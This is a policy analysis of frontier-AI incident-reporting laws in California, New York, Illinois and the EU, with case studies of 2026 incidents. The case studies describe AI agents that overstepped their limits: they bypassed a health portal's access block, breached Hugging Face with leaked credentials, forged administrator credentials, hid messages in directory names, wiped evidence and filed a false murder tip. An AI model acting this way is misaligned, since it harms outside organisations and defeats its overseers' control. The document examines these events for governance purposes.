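The Act's penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment and almost no revenue must report a critical safety incident, but the Act sets no fine if it doesn't. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2026 doesn't become "large" until 2027. The legislature seems to have expected problems like these. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, with the aim of having the "large"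 tier cover "well-resourced" developers.

### What large developers publish and file

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about those that are, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The Act requires a company only to describe how it "approaches" these subjects and then to do what it has described. It sets no safety standard for any of them.

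A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, which makes formerly voluntary promises enforceable. But this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove any promise precise enough to break. A company can revise its framework at any time, as long as it publishes a materially changed version within 30 days and explains why.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The basic items, which include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, provide almost no information about safety. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in the model cards they already publish. They can also redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why,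 and keep the full text for five years. The Act gives state officials no express right to read that full text.

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company makes a model available to others for use. Giving it to outsiders mainly for testing or development doesn't count. The law doesn't require notice of a training run either, so a company could use a powerful new model internally for months without publishing anything about it.

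The quarterly summaries partly fill this gap. Large developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The word "any" weakens this requirement, because the state only receives summaries of the assessments a company chose to make. A company that made none would probably be breaking its own framework, which has to explain how it assesses this risk. But even a thorough summary could leave out details that Charnock and colleagues think officials should ask for, such as how long the models work without human steering.

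### Critical safety incidents

Most of SB 53's definitions depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

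A developer has to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

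Only the item on deception covers events that haven't yet harmed anyone. If spies copy the weights of the world's best model and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to tell California. If a model escapes its developer's control and does $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, the developer probably doesn't have to report that either, because the damage is below the $1 billion threshold.

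CalMatters describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already happened. This is slightly unfair, because the law also covers deception by a model, but that provision is hard to apply. The company has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether the episode showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. Two honest safety teams could look at the same logs and disagree. A team that would rather not file a report can usually find a reason not to, and the state will not have the logs it would need to check that decision.

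The narrow definition also limits what officials can infer when a company files no report. A company can comply with SB 53 without reporting anything, even if its weights have been stolen, it has lost control of a model and it has had many near misses. After the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the list of reportable incidents, and in November *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for doing so.

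### Deadlines, contents and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police or another public safety agency instead of Cal OES.

A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The list doesn't include the cause, the evidence, the number of people affected or what the company has done to stop it happening again, so a company could probably comply with a single paragraph. If the company learns more later, it may amend its report but doesn't have to.

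Cal OES must review the reports that developers file, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand documents, interview engineers or inspect a model. The attorney general enforces SB 53 through civil lawsuits and has investigative powers under other laws. The office announced in 2026 that it had served a subpoena on OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Kwon and Casper observe that such powers help only officials who already suspect a problem.

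The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. A company that only just qualifies as large earns that much in less than 18 hours. A court case would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents, and a frontier developer probably worries more about these than about the fine.

### Whistleblowers in California

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts that prevent such reports. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter.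 If a report accuses a director, the company doesn't have to share it with that director.

An employee who sues under these rules has a fairly good chance of winning. Once the employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

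The Act's whistleblower protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but it defines those incidents more broadly than the reporting rules do. A theft of weights counts even if it leads only to loss of property, so a security engineer who works on preventing such thefts can qualify for protection even though the company would not have to report one. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report that their employer is breaking the law. That law is less useful when the employer has done nothing illegal, which would usually be the case with a near miss that the company keeps to itself.

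### How New York and Illinois differ

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. She signed the final version, which is closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note from April 2026. Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the three laws look deliberately coordinated. They use the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same four kinds of critical safety incident, so none of them counts a theft of model weights that hurts nobody as a critical safety incident.

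The newer laws in Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the practical difference may be larger because the clocks start at different points. California's clock starts when a developer discovers an incident, and a company could argue that it hadn't discovered one until it finished its investigation. In Illinois the clock starts when the company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In New York it starts from a reasonable belief "or" from a determination that an incident has occurred, which may give a slow company some room to argue for the later date.

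New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives this office the power to write rules, which Cal OES lacks. The office can consider requiring more information, including on what happened after a critical safety incident, without waiting for the legislature. As Kwon and Casper noted, large developers have to register with the office before operating a frontier model in the state. They also pay its running costs. The registration has to name three people who will answer officials' questions, so an official puzzled by an incident report will know whom to call. Cal OES has no such list under SB 53.

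New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject in their frameworks, which should make vague frameworks harder to defend. But the act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Illinois requires reports to go to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, so the attorney general, who can sue, gets them at once. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and other law firms' notes focus on the outside checks. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the state's most notable addition to the shared template, and Dunne writes that no other US jurisdiction requires it. The duty to publish a framework also starts on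 1 January 2028, a year after the duty to report incidents.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all material reasonably needed for the audit, including full versions of documents that the company redacted for the public. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that copy too, so a private auditor will be able to see material that state officials cannot.

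The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but not the separate section on incident reporting. An auditor should still look at how the company identifies incidents, because its framework has to cover that. But nothing requires the auditor to search the logs for incidents that the company should have reported and didn't.

Illinois and New York can both fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They also charge developers $1,000 a day for failing to register.

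### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before its release, which none of the state laws provides for.

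Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 55 doesn't define "undue delay", but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission accepts as a way of complying with the Act, sets deadlines in days. A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, is still bound by Article 55 and must show in another way that it complies.

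Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter also promise to send the AI Office a report on each new model before putting it on the European market. The report describes the model and explains how the company assessed and reduced the systemic risks and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A California transparency report includes some of the same information, but the company writes it for the public and can publish it on release day.

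For serious incidents, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by a group of European law firms, gives the Code's deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

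For incidents involving infrastructure or deaths, the reporting period begins once the company reasonably suspects that the model was responsible. After the first report, the company sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Commission has published a template for these reports. A company's first report must cover seven items: when the incident happened, who was harmed and how, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of the model's role, what the company has done or will do, and what it recommends officials do. Later reports add a root-cause analysis and any related patterns the company has found in monitoring its model, such as data on near misses. If the company doesn't know something yet, it must say so in the report. No US state law requires nearly as much. The European rules also require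 companies to collect the information in advance, because logs are easily overwritten before anyone realises they matter.

The Commission states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies will want to see whether the Commission acts accordingly, and the law firm act legal is also cautious about this assurance. The firm also points out a small flaw in the template, which has no clear field for marking a report as initial, interim or final. This may be inconvenient for an official handling reports from several companies on several incidents.

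The AI Office has much stronger powers than the American offices if a report seems to lack detail. It can demand documents, question the provider and evaluate the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a provider for failing to report or for ignoring a request for information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. For models that were on the European market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

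### Why "serious incident" fits models badly

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction "of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition works well for systems, which are finished products such as a program that reads X-rays. But Article 55 applies it to models, the trained networks that many different products may use.

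Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool from a software company, which built it on a frontier developer's model. The tool tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home, and the patient dies. The triage tool malfunctioned, but the cause is unclear. The model may have given a bad answer, or the software company may have given the model bad instructions or cut off half of the patient's message. The developer must report relevant information about serious incidents, but it may not know about this one until the hospital or the software company tells it. It then has to work out whether its model "indirectly" led to the death.

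This problem is probably manageable. The template covers the model's role and the evidence for it, so a developer can report early and say that it is unsure of the role.

Incidents inside a developer are harder to fit into the definition, because there may be no finished system and no harm of the listed kinds. If someone steals a model's weights but hasn't yet used them, it is unclear whether a serious incident has occurred. None of the four harms in the Act is a security breach, but the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches and explicitly mentions theft of weights. A cautious company will report the theft, though a less cautious one could plausibly argue from the text that the deadline applies only to breaches that have already led to one of the Act's harms.

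The Code applies throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the European market, and its preamble excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could therefore argue that Article 55 doesn't apply to a research model it never plans to sell. California's law defines harm more narrowly but is clearer about internal use, since it covers any frontier model and requires developers to report whether internal use was involved in an incident.

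### The four regimes compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of incident |
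| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, link to internal use | Same | Same | Seven items at first; later root cause and near-miss patterns |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office, sometimes national authorities |
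| Power to follow up | None for Cal OES; attorney general can sue | Office can require more by regulation; attorney general can sue | Officials can request redacted audit reports; attorney general can sue | AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

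Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that thieves have copied a model's weights and used them in an attack that injured someone. It would have to report to New York and Illinois by 4 March, to the AI Office by 6 March and to California by 16 March. If the thieves had hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report to any of the three states, and it would report to the AI Office only if it accepted the broader reading of the Code.

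CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared these laws with several other bills and voluntary schemes, and concluded that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws. CalMatters (2025) quotes critics of SB 53 who object that California's definition of catastrophe leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. The EU's broader rules will inform officials about some of these harms, but officials may also have to read many reports that have little to do with catastrophe.

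The state laws are also less secure than most statutes. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a federal law that would override them. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A contract that required secrecy about a military model could therefore prevent California from learning about an accident involving that model.

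All three states also let officials accept a report made under a future federal standard in place of a state report, if that standard is equivalent or stricter. In New York, the company would still have to send the state a copy. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits. California would require neither a copy nor audits, so Cal OES might depend on the federal government to pass reports on.

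### "Trust but verify"

The phrase "trust but verify" comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani et al., June 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his 2024 veto. Singer and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53. Lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. So the state should let companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Officials then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

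This is a sensible approach when lawmakers know little, and it explains some features of SB 53 that would otherwise look weak. A legislature that doesn't know which tests work has good reason not to require particular ones. Reviewing the definitions annually also makes sense if lawmakers expect to learn a lot each year.

But SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Companies choose their own danger thresholds, run their own assessments, and decide whether an incident is reportable. The state can punish false statements, and whistleblowers may expose some of them, but officials have few ways to discover them on their own without access to the underlying data. CSIS reports that the legislature added a requirement for outside evaluators to the bill in July 2025 and later removed it. New York did much the same with the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California now requires companies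 only to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by saying so.

Singer and colleagues also write that the state will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents. California has started on the first task. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, one setting up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and the other a state registry of auditors. The bills should produce auditors who can check developers' claims, and Illinois already has a law that will require developers to hire auditors.

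### Compliance so far

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre, where developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents there, although Cal OES only has to review developers' reports.

The office has not said how many reports it has received. A large developer that followed the default schedule should have sent about three internal-use summaries by December 2026, but these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Even a total of zero incident reports could mean that companies were hiding incidents, or that every company had obeyed a law that covers very few events.

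The clearest public sign of enforcement is a lawsuit on grounds that existed in California long before SB 53. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an attack by its models in July. The suit alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta's office has also said that it is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, but has not said what it has found.

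The European Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, and Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the incident reports it receives. The New York and Illinois laws have produced no results yet because they haven't taken effect.

The first official figures should come from California. From January 2027, according to the National Law Review, Cal OES will produce yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general will produce yearly summaries of whistleblowers' reports. SB 53 requires both to be anonymised and aggregated, which will be difficult with so few large developers. If Cal OES received only one or two reports, any useful detail might identify the company, so its first summary may contain little more than the number of reports.

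## How did governments learn of the AI incidents of 2026?

Between May and August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) repeatedly interfered with websites and computer systems that nobody had told them to touch. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the incidents happened during training or testing. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act were both in force, but there is no public sign that any government first learned of one of these incidents through a legally required report.

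Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that one such incident can start at least three clocks. The dates that matter to a government are when the agents acted, when the developer noticed, and when an official heard about it.

### RubyGems and a German wiki, May

RubyGems distributes free code written in the programming language Ruby. On 5 May, agents began uploading malicious packages to it, and on 11 and 12 May they uploaded more than 2,000, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. The maintainers closed new sign-ups for four days. The agents mostly used the packages to fetch publicly available UK local government documents. But they also tried to steal keys that would have let them publish code as other users, and researchers could not completely rule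 out that the agents had succeeded.

The non-profit Nightingale Collective worked out in September that OpenAI agents were responsible. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed author, and the agents had opened 49 of the same files as another group of OpenAI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that, as far as the researchers could learn from people in the RubyGems community, OpenAI had never told them. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the platform for what it called "benign tasks", but did not say in its statement when it first knew.

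The other group had taken over the dormant German wiki, also in May. Reuters first reported this on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards. Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees acknowledged they had known about the wiki for weeks. So the company knew about the wiki and decided not to tell the public, while in the RubyGems case it may not have looked.

No one was hurt in either case and the damage was far below $1 billion, so SB 53 did not apply. The EU duty probably didn't either, since neither event clearly caused one of the serious harms in the AI Act. The attempted theft of keys came closest. If it had succeeded, an attacker could have added malicious code to software that many other programs depend on. But it failed, and neither law requires companies to report near misses.

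### The Australian health portal, June

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked it from some of the information it was looking for. The agent bypassed the restriction, opened files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server. The Australian government said the agent had not reached individual medical records.

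OpenAI found the breach on 11 August and notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the company emailed an inbox that researchers normally use to report possible software flaws. Services Australia took five days to review the message and pass it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

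Officials learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about it for the first 54 days and was still investigating during the other 30. OpenAI apologised on 29 September. It explained that it had wanted to give the government a full account, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

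Wanting to investigate first is a common and defensible reason for delay. A company that reports early will get some facts wrong, and a government may overreact to them. Anthropic could cite the export controls of June as an example. But the portal was still running while OpenAI investigated, and the Australians, who alone could inspect their own servers, could have been checking it for damage.

OpenAI also decided which events qualified for disclosure. Its agents had affected two state agencies as well, in New South Wales and Victoria. OpenAI judged that a fourth case, involving the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That may well be right, but the institute would be better placed to judge because it knows which of its pages are supposed to be public.

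Albanese's government threatened legal consequences, but the published accounts cite no Australian law that gave OpenAI a deadline for reporting. SB 53 would not have helped because nobody was injured, and neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires anyone to report to Australia. A country without its own reporting law depends on the company or another government to tell it about an incident.

The Australian government could have learned of the intrusion from its own systems, but they failed to detect it. Its investigation will also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

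### Hugging Face, July

The breach of Hugging Face is the best documented of these incidents because the victim and the developer both published accounts of it.

OpenAI had its first warning weeks before the breach. According to its report of 26 August, the agents wrote their first note to one another on 12 May and first accessed the internet without authorisation on 26 May. An internal team noticed examples of both in late May. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared piece of company infrastructure until it failed. The leaders who handled the resulting security incident did not realise that the agents had built a message board, so they repaired the system and let the cybersecurity tests resume.

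By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the message board. Two days later one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally left in public. Over the next few days the agents took control of parts of the company's production systems while looking for answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the breach of its systems itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It did not know whose agent it was. By then it had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. So officials apparently first learned of the breach from its victim, which reported it as a crime by an unknown attacker.

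OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask about the attack, without realising that its own models were behind it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how it found out. On 19 July OpenAI's security team began investigating suspicious activity on its own network. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that the team had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. It told the public on 21 July.

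OpenAI took ten days to find out that its agents had broken into another company, though it acted quickly once it knew. It would probably have found out even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, because the stolen credentials pointed there. The late-May sightings came more than six weeks before the breach. If someone had been required to write them up as a near miss, the people handling the July outage might have recognized what was happening, even if no official had read the report.

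### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach

California officials said the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The breach clearly doesn't fit three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody stole OpenAI's model weights, and no catastrophe occurred. OpenAI lost control of a frontier model, but the law covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

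The episode comes closer to fitting the remaining category, deception that subverts the developer's controls and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents hid messages in directory names and forged administrator credentials, which a lawyer could reasonably call deceptive, and OpenAI itself described the episode as a "warning shot" for the world. The law excludes tests designed to provoke this sort of deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to find out whether models could exploit software flaws. KQED's claim that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running therefore seems too strong.

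California's officials took the narrower of two defensible readings of the law. In favor of that reading, the agents seem to have been trying to pass a test and may not have been trying to fool OpenAI at all. It is also unclear whether the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe or only revealed a risk that already existed. The New York and Illinois laws would have left the same doubt if they had been in force.

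The gap was partly deliberate. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments to SB 53 that narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. After the breach, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The site also found that the law had missed the German wiki and the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed over the summer.

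OpenAI has since asked California to amend the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover what happened at Hugging Face and the Australian portal, but not the German wiki or a model that lies to the police through a public web form. The monitoring requirement would not by itself oblige developers to report what they find.

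### Did EU law require OpenAI to report it?

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was required to, because a cautious company might notify the AI Office simply to stay on good terms with it.

Whether Article 55 of the AI Act applied depends first on which model caused the damage, because the Act excludes some models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model that drove most of the attack, which would mean that this model was never on any market.

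But OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, had described the model differently. It attributed the breach to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The difference matters legally because the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, applies before release as well as after, so it would cover a model being prepared for release. A model that will never be released has a much stronger claim to the exclusion. There may be an innocent explanation, since OpenAI made the first statement a day after it connected the two incidents and may have later changed its plans for the model. An official who wanted to know which description was right would still have to ask OpenAI.

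Sol's involvement weakens the case for an exemption. OpenAI's wording implies that Sol had already been released, and the company reported in August that Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was on the European market, Article 55 applied to OpenAI for Sol's part in the attack, whatever the other model's status.

Even a purely internal model loses the exclusion if its use is essential to a product or affects people's rights. OpenAI runs these tests partly to decide what safeguards its products need, so the Commission could argue that the tests are essential to those products. That argument would bring nearly all safety research within the Act. The agents also obtained some private data, which would strengthen the argument about rights if it included Europeans' personal data, but neither company has said that it did.

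It is also unclear whether the harm was serious enough to report. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site, but it had to investigate dozens of compromised servers and replace credentials. That may count as serious harm to property, one of the harms that make an incident reportable, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for "serious".

The Code fits the facts better, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If the five days began on 20 July, when OpenAI understood what had happened, a first report was due on 25 July. GovAI's brief does not give the date of OpenAI's notice, so outsiders can't tell whether the notice would have met that deadline. Either way, the Commission couldn't impose fines until 2 August.

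On balance, the case for a duty to report is stronger under the Code than under the Act, and stronger for Sol than for the internal model that did most of the damage. A company with a less publicised incident and more aggressive lawyers could have argued that it had nothing to report. GovAI also criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation after a report, or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

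### The UK AI Security Institute's own test, July

The British government learned of one incident because it happened during the institute's own July test of Mythos 5, when an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. The institute revealed this on 4 August, according to a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Fortune (2026) adds that the agents wiped evidence of what they had done.

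The test took place in July, so the public learned of it between four and 34 days later. No reporting law applied to the institute, because SB 53 and the AI Act impose duties on developers. The institute still disclosed its own embarrassing failure. This is weak evidence about what developers would do, because a public body that tests models has less to lose from such news than a company that sells them.

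### Visa applications and a false murder tip, disclosed in October

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing its cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it announced three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, which it did not name. Members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside security firm involved in the tests, had noticed anything odd before 23 July. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar repeats the question because Anthropic's first reply had not answered it, but members cannot compel an answer by letter any more than an official can by telephone.

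A wider batch of disclosures followed on 9 October. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

Another case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was generating example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website, saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts or submitting anything destructive,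 but not from filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, but Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the first 72.

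Anthropic also briefed the White House and said it had notified every agency involved, without naming them publicly. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that on 9 October the company told the SI Force, the White House body on AI, what it had discovered in late September. A federal official replied that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional", although no federal statute required it.

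SB 53 did not cover any of this, since nobody was hurt and Haiku 4.5 may be too small to count as a frontier model under the law. The false tip did no harm because a spam filter blocked it. But a small model that sent thousands of tips, all more convincing than this one, could waste a lot of police time while staying well below the law's compute threshold and causing far less than a billion dollars of damage.

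### The delays compared

The table gives the earliest date on which each government is publicly known to have heard of an incident, or could have read news of it. Where the public record lacks a date, the table gives the delay as a range or a minimum.

| Incident | Agents acted | Developer noticed | Government heard | From whom | Delay in days | Duty under SB 53 or the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
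| RubyGems | From 5 May | Not public | September | Outside researchers, publicly | At least 119 | Unlikely |
| German wiki | May | Not public | 4 September | Reuters, publicly | At least 96 | Unlikely |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | By 9 October | Anthropic | Up to 161 | Unlikely |
| Australian portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | OpenAI | 84 | Unlikely |
| Hugging Face | From 10 July | 20 July | By 16 July | The victim | 6 or fewer | Not SB 53; arguable in the EU |
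| UK test | July | Not public | By 4 August | Its own testers | 34 or fewer | None on the tester |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Anthropic | 81 | Unlikely |

Delays were shortest in the two incidents that someone other than the developer could notice. Hugging Face monitors its own servers, and the British institute was running the test. When officials had to wait for the developer to tell them, they usually waited months.

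Even a strict reporting deadline would have left long waits. Suppose a law had covered all these incidents and required a report within 72 hours of discovery, as New York's and Illinois's laws will for critical safety incidents. Australia would have heard by 14 August, 57 days after the breach and 27 days sooner than it did. The Philadelphia police would have heard by 1 October, 75 days after the tip and only six days sooner than they did. Under California's 15-day limit, Anthropic could have waited until 13 October, six days longer than it did. OpenAI published its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after working it out, sooner than either deadline would have required.

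A reporting deadline would have made a significant difference in Australia, but little in the other two cases where the dates are known. Most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident, and companies can't report what they haven't noticed. Better monitoring can shorten that delay. OpenAI says its current systems would have caught the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review, and that it has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned.

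A law might also have led companies to look for incidents earlier, and this may matter more than the deadline. One accident prompted much of the searching in 2026. OpenAI began reviewing its past training and testing after the Hugging Face accident, and found the Australian breach during that review. If Hugging Face's security team had been less alert, Australia might still not know about the breach.

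### What companies chose to tell

Defenders of voluntary disclosure can point out that the companies published far more than the short description SB 53 would have required. OpenAI published a long technical report with a timeline that included warnings it had missed, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent report the same day. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications and the murder tip, though few people would have traced either to a Claude model. A mandatory form would probably not have produced the quotations from the agents' private reasoning that appear in OpenAI's report.

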